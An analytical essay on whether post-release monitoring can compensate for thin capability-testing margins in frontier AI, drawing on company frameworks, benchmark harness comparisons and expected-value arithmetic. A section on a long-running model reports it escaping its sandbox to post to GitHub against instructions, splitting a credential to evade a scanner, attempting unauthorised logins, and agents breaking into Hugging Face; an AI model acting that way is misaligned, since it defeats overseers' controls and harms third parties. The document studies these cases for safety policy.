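# Whether monitoring after release can make up for thin capability-testing margins before it

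## What an elicitation margin is and why it can be thin

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. If the tests find no such ability, a company can make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause such harm. If the model does have the ability, the company has to concede that it could help an attacker and argue instead that refusals, filters and account checks will keep attackers from getting that help.

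Tests rarely show everything a model can do. Users find better prompts, write better software around the model and spend more computing time on it than the testers did, and some keep doing so for months after release. Developers therefore leave a margin between the capability their tests found and the level they would call dangerous. A wide margin means holding back or restricting models that may be harmless. Developers also monitor their models in use, and some can tighten access if the use looks worse than they expected from the tests. The question is whether this monitoring lets them leave a thinner margin.

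### How an inability argument works

The reasoning starts from a threat model, an account of how someone could get from having the model to causing the harm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models, analysts identify the main paths to a severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make them possible. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level. The general term is capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could add substantially to a severe harm. Testers then measure the model against the threshold. If it falls short, Google deems the risk acceptable without requiring safeguards, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" for a substantial contribution. If the model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards reduce the remaining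 risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a common version of the argument. Experts identify a bottleneck, a step that now stops most would-be attackers, such as skilled work in a biological laboratory. If novices who have the model still cannot carry out the laboratory protocols, the bottleneck remains, and the developer concludes that the model would add little risk even if everyone had it.

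Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. It matters when testers conclude from a failed test that a model cannot do a task. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it did not do it with those prompts, tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) observes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. The study audits academic papers, many of which test old models with bare prompts. A large developer will usually do better than that, but its failed tests are limited in the same way.

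The Forum lists several ways in which testers can record a failure where an attacker would succeed:

- Safety training makes a model refuse, and the refusal hides an ability that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusal) or some cheap retraining would expose. Developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals for testing.
- A poor prompt or a broken tool can look like a lack of skill.
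- A model may fail with the tools of today and pass with tools that appear next year.
- Two models that each fail alone may succeed together, if one is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

More effort removes some of these errors, but it is hard to know how much is enough. The Forum proposes matching what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources. Google concedes that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and says its tests should therefore be conservative. It makes one exception, for the ability to speed up AI research, because it does not expect any other group to try much harder than its own staff to elicit that ability. This exception is reasonable, but for biology or hacking the developer still has to guess how hard outsiders will try.

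### The margin as a quantity

Write T for the capability threshold and M for the capability that the testers measured. Write G(t) for the elicitation gap at time t after release, which is the difference between what the testers got from the model and what the most capable users get from it by then. The inability argument holds for as long as

M + G(t) < T.

The elicitation margin is T − M, the distance between the tested capability and the threshold. The same condition can then be written as G(t) < T − M, which means the gap has to stay smaller than the margin.

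G(t) can start above zero, because some users may be better at elicitation than the testers on the day of release. It usually grows, because techniques spread and few people give up a good one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that better prompting or tools may bring out abilities months after launch that were out of reach before. It advises developers to leave "buffer room" for this, or to treat a test result as valid only for a limited time.

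Suppose that testers measure a model by the longest tasks it can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work, and that experts set the threshold at 8 hours. If the testers get the model to complete 5-hour tasks, the margin is a factor of 8/5, or 1.6, and users exhaust it once they get the model to complete tasks 60% longer than the testers did. (The inequality above then applies to logarithms, with a margin of log 8 − log 5 = log 1.6.) The growth rates here are only illustrative. If the best users start level with the testers and the task length they can elicit grows by 5% a month, the margin lasts between nine and ten months. At 10% a month it lasts about five. If the best users are already 20% ahead at release, at 6 hours, the remaining margin is a factor of 1.33, which lasts about six months at 5% a month.

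The threshold is at least as uncertain as the test result. According to the Forum, one of the hardest parts of the exercise is determining what level of performance would meaningfully lower the barriers to harm. If the true threshold in the example could be anywhere from 6 to 10 hours, the margin could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.

### How large the gap can be

Some evidence on the size of G(t) comes from comparisons that keep the model fixed and change only the harness, which is the software around the model that feeds it information, stores its notes and runs its tools.

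In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning benchmarks, published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, so the like-for-like comparison runs along the rows:

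| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who has only the Standard harness could raise the effort from high to max, gain about 8 points, and reasonably think she was approaching the model's ceiling. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness at max effort adds another 36 points, and the run costs less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. The size of a testing budget is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's ability the testers have reached. For release decisions, it matters that OpenAI designed the features the Provider Adapter harness uses. The developer would have known about them in this case, while an outside evaluator with a neutral set-up would have underestimated the model.

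*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider spread, found by AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. Pass rates for a fixed model ranged from about 20% to about 80% across publicly ranked harnesses, on a benchmark of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The low end of that range comes from the worst harness, which no serious tester would pick. Other comparisons show smaller differences. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, OpenAI's older model GPT-5 scores between 33.9% and 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the harness. The survey also cautions that the harness doesn't account for all improvement, since a newer generation of model in the same harness often gains more than 10%. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports on four models in four harnesses across all 89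 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. For one of the models, MiniMax, switching between two harnesses changed the score by 18 points. The best harness also differed from model to model, so the set-up that got the most out of a tester's last model may not get the most out of the next.

The ARC-AGI-3 and terminal benchmark scores show that differences of tens of points can come from software alone, without retraining the model. They don't show whether a margin of 1.6 is enough, because neither benchmark measures a dangerous capability and a percentage of tasks passed can't be converted into a multiple of task length.

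Riegler and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a real danger, though its result is harder to interpret. They asked a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to find nine weaknesses planted in a piece of software. The model recovered all nine when it ran inside a full pipeline with hand-written pattern detection, a stock of prepared exploits and a tool that confirms crashes. Without the handcrafted parts, it recovered none that a crash confirmed. Riegler and colleagues conclude that evaluators who report one score for the whole pipeline credit the model with ability that belongs to the software around it.

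G(t) should count what users achieve with the new model and their best software, beyond what the same software achieves with the models they already have. The definition of a threshold supports this, since it is based on what a model could add. Which component supplied the skill makes no difference to the victim of an attack, but it matters to a developer deciding on a release, because if the same pipeline works as well with any small model already in circulation, holding back the new one prevents nothing.

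A better score can also mean different things depending on how many attempts it allows. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares a small model in an optimised harness with a larger reference model. On LawBench, a legal benchmark, the small model led by 16 points when each had a single attempt. By the eleventh attempt the lead had reversed, and with 64 attempts the larger model succeeded at least once on 60% of the tasks and the small one on 56%. An attacker who can easily check each attempt and try again needs only one success, so testers who count only single attempts will get the wrong M for that attacker. The single-attempt score is the better guide for an attack that has to work the first time.

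### How developers and regulators have stated the margin

The earliest company frameworks measured the buffer in computing power. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and set a target of a sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, set goals of testing at every sixfold increase and keeping an "adequate" buffer of unstated size. These multiples mainly addressed the risk that a model still in training would pass the threshold before the next round of tests. They are of little use for estimating how much more capability users could draw out of a finished model after release.

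Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, describes risk assessment without any such multiple. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the rate of progress suggests that the "safety buffer" has become inadequate, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the model still looks distant from that level and the risk looks acceptable, Google may update the threshold. Google also lists monitoring after release among the sources it consults as appropriate. A buffer that moves with the evidence may well be better than a fixed number, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework how large the buffer was for any particular release.

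In the European Union the margin has entered a regulatory text. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 applies to the most capable of these models. Signatories are to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, and to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for three kinds of error:

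- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- weaknesses of the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- safeguards that fail or that someone gets round.

G(t) stands for capability gains and under-elicitation. A developer has some basis for estimating the margin if it has recorded the past accuracy of similar assessments, such as how far users of its earlier models exceeded its test results. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and a company may show compliance by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling a model, since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

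Measure 4.1 of the AI Office's text gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" to the risk. An appendix sets a minimum for the testing effort. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, as well as the tools and software with which they expect people to use the model. Measure 3.5 separately requires monitoring after release, partly to learn whether a risk has stopped being acceptable. Measure 4.1 neither provides for nor forbids a smaller margin for a company that monitors well.

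### Which model the testers measure

Part of the margin can be lost before release. A developer can test the model it is about to release, or it can test an earlier version and require a buffer large enough that the later one is very unlikely to be dangerous. Testing the final model measures M for the model users will get, but it pushes the work into the last weeks before launch, when delay is most expensive and the temptation to hurry is strongest. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations.

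Testing an earlier version of the model eases the schedule but reduces the margin. If D is the capability that the model gains between the test and the release, the condition becomes M + D + G(t) < T. In the running example, an earlier version might have managed tasks of 4 hours, an apparent margin of a factor of 2. If later training brings the model to 5 hours, that uses up a factor of 1.25 before launch and leaves 1.6 to cover the gains users make afterward.

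Developers try to keep D small or at least known. Some test a nearby snapshot of the model and use automated measures to check that later changes stay within bounds. The Frontier Model Forum calls these techniques "not yet reliable" and says developers therefore estimate the change conservatively. Google makes a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks whether capabilities have risen materially and repeats the full assessment only if the rise could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An updated model can therefore be released after a lighter check, with the full assessment done only on an earlier version.

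### The question about monitoring

After release, a developer can monitor field indicators, which are real-world measurements that would show that an assumption of the safety argument is failing. In the example, the assumption is that no user gets the model to complete 8-hour tasks. If outsiders start to complete 6- or 7-hour tasks with it, the developer learns that the gap is using up the margin, possibly before anyone is harmed. The monitoring methods in the Code include public leaderboards, bug bounties, privacy-preserving usage logs, and searches of software repositories, known malware and online forums.

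How a model is released determines how much its developer can monitor and control it. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can change or withdraw access. Anyone can download, copy and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can see only public signs of use and cannot control the copies.

Let R₀(m) be the risk of severe harm from a release with margin m = T − M and no monitoring, and let R₁(m) be the risk from the same release when the developer monitors and acts on what it finds. Suppose a developer would accept R₀(m). Monitoring then makes up for a smaller margin m′ if R₁(m′) is no higher than R₀(m). If monitoring lowers the risk at all, and risk changes smoothly with the margin, some reduction in the margin is always possible. The reduction may be too small to matter, and its size depends above all on whether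 a warning would come in time for the developer to act on it.

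## The case for relying on monitoring after release

OpenAI releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and revises its safeguards before releasing the next. It calls this practice iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, OpenAI argues that AI capability grows gradually and that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

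This view supports relying on monitoring, as do three other arguments that don't depend on it. Users discover things about a model that testers cannot. A margin wide enough for every conceivable capability gain would hold back useful models that never become dangerous. And a developer that can still restrict a hosted model after release should take that into account when deciding whether to release it.

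### Evidence that exists only after release

Users as a group are not limited by a budget and a deadline, as test teams are. Suppose that, on average, one attempt in 100,000 finds a prompt or tool that brings out a dangerous ability. Testers who make 10,000 independent attempts have about a 10% chance of finding one, while users who together make a million are almost certain to. The developer could pay for more attempts, but its testers would mostly use them to look for dangers they already have in mind.

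Tests before release may look for the wrong dangers. Outside developers and researchers began using OpenAI's models through its servers in June 2020. Looking back on the first two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. The first conclusion is more persuasive because it reflects badly on OpenAI's foresight, whereas OpenAI, which sells access to its models, has an interest in the second.

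OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework treats a single round of elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in use. Developers can learn how large the elicitation gap G(t) becomes only by observing the model in use.

But users can use a technique as soon as they find it, while the developer learns of it only if someone reports it or it leaves a trace in the logs. Attackers may therefore learn from the million attempts in the example before the company does.

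### What tests missed in a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, gives a detailed example involving a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not caught.

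In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment, was meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one found a weakness after an hour and uploaded the result.

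In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation servers. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran. It stated openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a plan, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

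OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
- It gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

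OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources, and failed. OpenAI restored limited internal access after the replay, and several weeks later it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

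The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, it published no catch rate, and it notes that the model may not have attempted the same actions the second time. The episode as a whole is better evidence, because real use exposed failures that existing tests had missed.

OpenAI's experience is relevant to inability arguments only by analogy. The people using the model were inside OpenAI and had little reason to hide their work, whereas someone planning an attack has reason to hide theirs. The failures also involved what the model did without permission, rather than what it was capable of doing. OpenAI does not report that tests had placed the model below a capability threshold and that later use showed it was above.

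The company could not fully undo the leak either. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 produced one of the six after reading the submission during a test by another company. The leaked idea was a harmless training technique.

Monitoring also helps only where the developer applies it. Later that summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company has since widened the coverage. When OpenAI replayed the incident, the expanded system alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had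 entered Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### The cost of a margin that is too wide

A wider margin makes an inability argument safer but holds back more models. Suppose the developer releases a model without special safeguards only if its measured capability is at or below T/k, where T is the threshold and k is the required margin. With the 8-hour threshold from the earlier example, a margin of 1.6 allows models that can complete tasks of up to 5 hours, while a margin of 4 lowers the limit to 2 hours.

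If the task length of a company's best models doubles every six months (an assumed rate), it takes about eight months, or 1.3 doublings, to grow from 2 hours to 5. The wider margin therefore makes the company stop about eight months earlier. If users never get more than 1.5 times the tested task length out of any of these models, even the 5-hour model reaches at most 7.5 hours, which is below the threshold, so the wider margin would have prevented no harm.

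Some of the loss would fall on the fields the margin is meant to protect. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version of its policy on severe risks, OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous, including those in biology and cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them.

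A cautious company may also fail to reduce the total risk if its competitors are less cautious. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. But any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them did, margins would shrink across the industry and no one would be safer.

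Monitoring would let a developer release more of the harmless models, though it also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of internal work uses roughly 20% as much as the monitored models use to generate their output.

How wide a margin should be also depends on the harm it guards against. It may be worth holding back ten harmless models to stop one that would have contributed to an epidemic, but not to stop one that would have helped with ordinary fraud.

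### The choice that remains after release

After releasing a hosted model, the developer can still tighten its filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. It can therefore weigh the benefits and dangers again as it learns more, which it couldn't usefully do if the release were irrevocable. Economists call this freedom to act later, on better information, a real option, and it has value even if the developer never uses it.

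A simple calculation shows how much it can matter. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model that proves harmless, p the chance that users push it past the threshold, and H the harm they then do if nobody stops them. Leaving out any benefit from a model that turns out to be dangerous, a release that nobody can reverse has an expected value of

(1 − p)B − pH.

Suppose that the developer monitors the model and, if it becomes dangerous, manages to restrict it before the harm with probability s. The expected value becomes

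(1 − p)B − p(1 − s)H.

The option adds psH to the value of release. If B = 1, p = 5% and H = 50, release without the option has a value of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, and the developer should hold the model back. If monitoring prevents the harm in 80% of cases, the value rises to 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and the developer should release. The break-even point is 62% of cases (s = 0.62). If the harm is a hundred times larger (H = 5,000), monitoring has to prevent it in more than 99.6% of cases for release to be the better choice.

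The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that defending this argument takes more than a general ability to switch the model off. The developer also needs an estimate, for each kind of harm, of how often a warning would come in time and lead to an effective response.

Holding a model back also preserves a choice, since the developer can still release it next month, and holding back is usually easier to reverse than releasing. The option argument therefore favours release only when waiting would not produce the same information, so it depends on the earlier claim that some evidence exists only after release. Some of that evidence can come from a smaller release, and OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions release to trusted users or in constrained environments as possibilities for riskier models.

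### Learning from one model about the next

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could then prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt to each. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιεύει νέο πλαίσιο αρχών για την AGI* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI repeated the point about adaptation in a set of principles in April 2026 and added that iterative deployment was not its only safety strategy.

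A developer can use field records from earlier models to estimate how much more users will get out of the next one than testers do. If users of a company's last three models got at most 40% more out of them than its testers did, then a factor of 1.4, with some allowance for error, is a reasonable margin for the fourth. The records are much less useful for estimating where the threshold lies or what would happen beyond it, because the earlier models all stayed below it.

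The estimate also assumes that the fourth model resembles the first three. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in an interview for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 statement, which describes lessons from earlier models and other training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

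The predecessors of OpenAI's long-running model of 2026 had stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, so experience with them gave OpenAI little warning of a model that would work for an hour to find a way through. The incident supports the argument that use reveals what tests miss, but it counts against the argument that experience with one model prepares a developer for the next.

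Critics and OpenAI also disagree about the history of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model because of concerns about misuse, then released a partial version and, after some months, the whole model. In its 2025 statement, the company called this an example of the outsized caution that follows from believing AI advances in sudden jumps.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was there at the time, rejected that account. Nolan reports his argument that the GPT-2 launch was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that it wasn't motivated by belief in a sudden jump. Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He argued that in OpenAI's version of the story, concerns are alarmist and the company keeps shipping unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent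 danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

Brundage is right that a stepwise release fits OpenAI's present philosophy. The lack of harm from GPT-2 doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that critics wanted the full model released openly at once, when nobody understood what the effects would be. It turned out to be harmless, but the purpose of a stepwise release is to find that out while the developer can still turn the model off.

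Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, as long as the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. He expects further jumps in capability, when the old safeguards may fail just as failures become more dangerous. He thinks a company that waits for visible effects before reacting to exponential growth will react too late. He would allow much bolder steps with a hosted model than with an open-weight one, because the developer has better remedies if something goes wrong.

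Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, objects to gradual rollouts more broadly. He told Nolan that they may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully mitigated them.

The argument from experience still holds despite these objections when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last. But a developer can know this before release only by testing the new model, and weak elicitation could make a large increase in capability look small.

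### How much weight company policies give to monitoring

Anthropic comes closest to accepting monitoring as a main defence. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Once a model reaches this threshold, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on" violations of the usage policy. The developer also needs a strong case that attackers could not reliably keep jailbreaking past these measures.

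Read literally, the words "and/or" would allow an argument based on fast detection alone, without any restrictions. But they appear in recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Its own plan for the same threshold combines several defences, including classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls, bug bounties and threat intelligence. The provision covers models that have already reached the threshold. It addresses how well safeguards must work and gives no guidance on how thin a margin may be below the threshold.

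For sabotage by AI systems themselves, Anthropic recommends combining monitoring with capability tests. The tests should show that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which the company notes would generally be sabotage that goes unnoticed. Here the developer uses the tests partly to establish that its monitoring would work.

Google considers past incidents when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. For a model that has reached a threshold for misuse, it weighs the effectiveness of the safeguards, the scale of the release, what other public models can already do, and "the historical incidence and severity of related events." A record of few or minor incidents can therefore count in favour of a release. Google's framework does not define a related event or state how much weight the record should get. For models that reach a critical level in AI research, Google lists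 the severity of related events but not how often they have happened.

A footnote in Google's framework comes closer to allowing control to replace testing. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. It may do so even if the model has reached a critical level, though the framework then provides for a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptably safe. The exception is justified mainly by the choice of users, so it does not support a thin margin in a public release.

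OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches its High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. The newsletter ailabwatch criticised the 2025 version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* because the passages on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell how much OpenAI would rely on monitoring to justify a release.

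A new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may answer that. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include no replacement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes monitoring as one layer of protection alongside sandboxing, model alignment and safeguards that block dangerous use.

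### Whether monitoring excuses weak elicitation

None of the companies discussed here argues outright that good monitoring makes thorough elicitation unnecessary. OpenAI, which argues most directly for learning from use, wrote in its July post that evaluations before deployment "remain essential." Its governance framework also requires safety margins, and the company reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

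On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in the model. The margin seemed to have gone, so OpenAI assumed the worse case while it ran further evaluations. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, as it explains in *Path to Astra*.

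OpenAI puts monitoring ahead of testing for one kind of harm, the use of models to manipulate people on a large scale. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would rely instead on its terms of service and on watching for violations after release. Its governance framework of May 2026 keeps manipulation as a risk category but describes the approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues there that many of these risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after deployment "rather than model evaluations before deployment."

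An influence campaign usually needs many messages over time, which gives a developer a chance to notice it and close the accounts. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, tracks capabilities whose harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable," among other criteria. Monitoring is least able to make up for a missed capability in those cases, so OpenAI's reasoning about manipulation does not carry over to biological weapons.

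A developer can better defend a thin margin by treating a model just below the threshold as if it were above it. If the developer already has safeguards strong enough for a dangerous model, it can apply them to this one too, and an underestimate of M will then do much less damage. The developer gives up the inability argument and relies on the safeguards instead, with all their drawbacks for users. It still needs good elicitation to choose the right safeguards. Under Anthropic's recommendations, protections for the lower weapons threshold have to stop individuals and small teams, while those for new kinds of weapons have to stop well-resourced groups. A developer that has badly underestimated its model could choose the weaker set.

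## The case for settling capability before release

A wide margin protects people even if no one notices a problem, because users never get the model past the capability threshold. Monitoring can help only after someone does something with the model that the developer can observe. If that is a failed attempt or a published demonstration, the developer still has time to restrict the model, but if it is a successful attack, monitoring can prevent only later attacks.

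The case against relying on monitoring is weak for harms that come in many small instances, such as fraud, because a developer that stops the fraud early prevents most of the damage. It is stronger for biological weapons, where the first successful attack may do nearly all the damage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compare AI with older high-risk industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. After an air crash, for example, investigators can look for the fault and regulators can ground other aircraft of the same type. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global in scale, which would leave no chance to learn gradually from accidents.

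However, attackers usually have to prepare, and a developer that detects the preparation can act before the first successful attack. The asymmetry is most serious when preparation is short or the developer cannot see it.

### Why a low probability does not settle the matter

Even if catastrophes of this kind are very unlikely, as a developer may argue, the expected loss also depends on their severity. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

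Suppose a model has a 10% chance of enabling $10 million of fraud, spread over many small thefts, and a 0.1% chance of enabling a single attack that costs $200 billion. The expected loss is $1 million from the fraud and $200 million from the attack, even though the attack is a hundred times less likely.

Now suppose the developer monitors the model and stops the fraud after a tenth of it has taken place. The expected loss from fraud falls to $100,000. If the developer learns of the attack only from the damage, the expected loss from the attack stays at $200 million. A wider margin that cut the chance of the attack from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce that expected loss by $180 million, and would be worthwhile if holding the model back cost less than that.

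This reasoning doesn't justify holding back every model that might conceivably cause an enormous loss, because the loss has to be weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $200 billion has an expected cost of $200, which would not justify a day's delay. The probability must also include only the risk that this release adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they already have.

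A harder problem is that nobody can measure such small probabilities well. If the chance of the attack is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between $2 million and $200 million, and the right decision may change within that range. Company policies offer little help, because none of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined expressed the risk a company would accept as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI gives a severity but no clear probability, so outsiders cannot check whether a margin is wide enough by the company's own standards.

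### Giving testers an advantage over users

An inability argument assumes that testers tried at least as hard as later users will. Users of a popular model will make far more attempts than any test team, so testers have to get more out of each attempt.

A standard statistical bound shows how much more. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases its analysis of safety testing on this bound, which dates from 1983. Suppose users will make a million attempts and the developer wants to be 95% sure that none succeeds. The chance of success per attempt must then be below about 1 in 20 million. If testers make attempts like those of the users, they would need about 60 million attempts, all failures, to establish this. That is sixty times the number users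 will make. If the testers' methods make each attempt a hundred times as likely to succeed, 600,000 failures are enough.

Real attempts are not independent, because people copy what works, but the calculation shows why extra access can help testers more than extra hours. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model that has not learned to refuse, by training the model further on the dangerous task, or by using technical features that outsiders don't have. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend testing models both with and without their safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

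The margin also lasts longer if testers get better results from the model than users can at release. In the earlier example, with a tested result of 5 hours, a threshold of 8 hours and growth of 5% a month, the margin lasted between nine and ten months if the best users started level with the testers. If the testers' result is instead 20% above the best users' result at release, those users start at about 4.2 hours and take a little over 13 months to reach the threshold.

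In early 2025, few developers tested in a way that gave them a clear advantage. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published detailed comparisons of its o1 model with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions for dangerous knowledge of weapons, but did not specify how often they still refused. Meta tested hacking ability using models that supposedly had no guardrails, but these still refused some requests.

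Google's published tests for dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. But Google's cloud service let customers retrain two Gemini 1.5 models on any data, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove. On the published record, some customers could therefore do more to draw out the model's abilities than the testers had. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, mostly tested finished models with the same kind of access as customers.

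In its framework, Google asks for conservative tests because outsiders may try harder than it does. Its testers try to use software, computing power and other aids suited to the systems that people are likely to build with the model. Google does not say how conservative the tests need to be. If the best outsiders are already ahead of the testers at release, G(0) is above zero, and Google would have to lower its alert thresholds by at least G(0).

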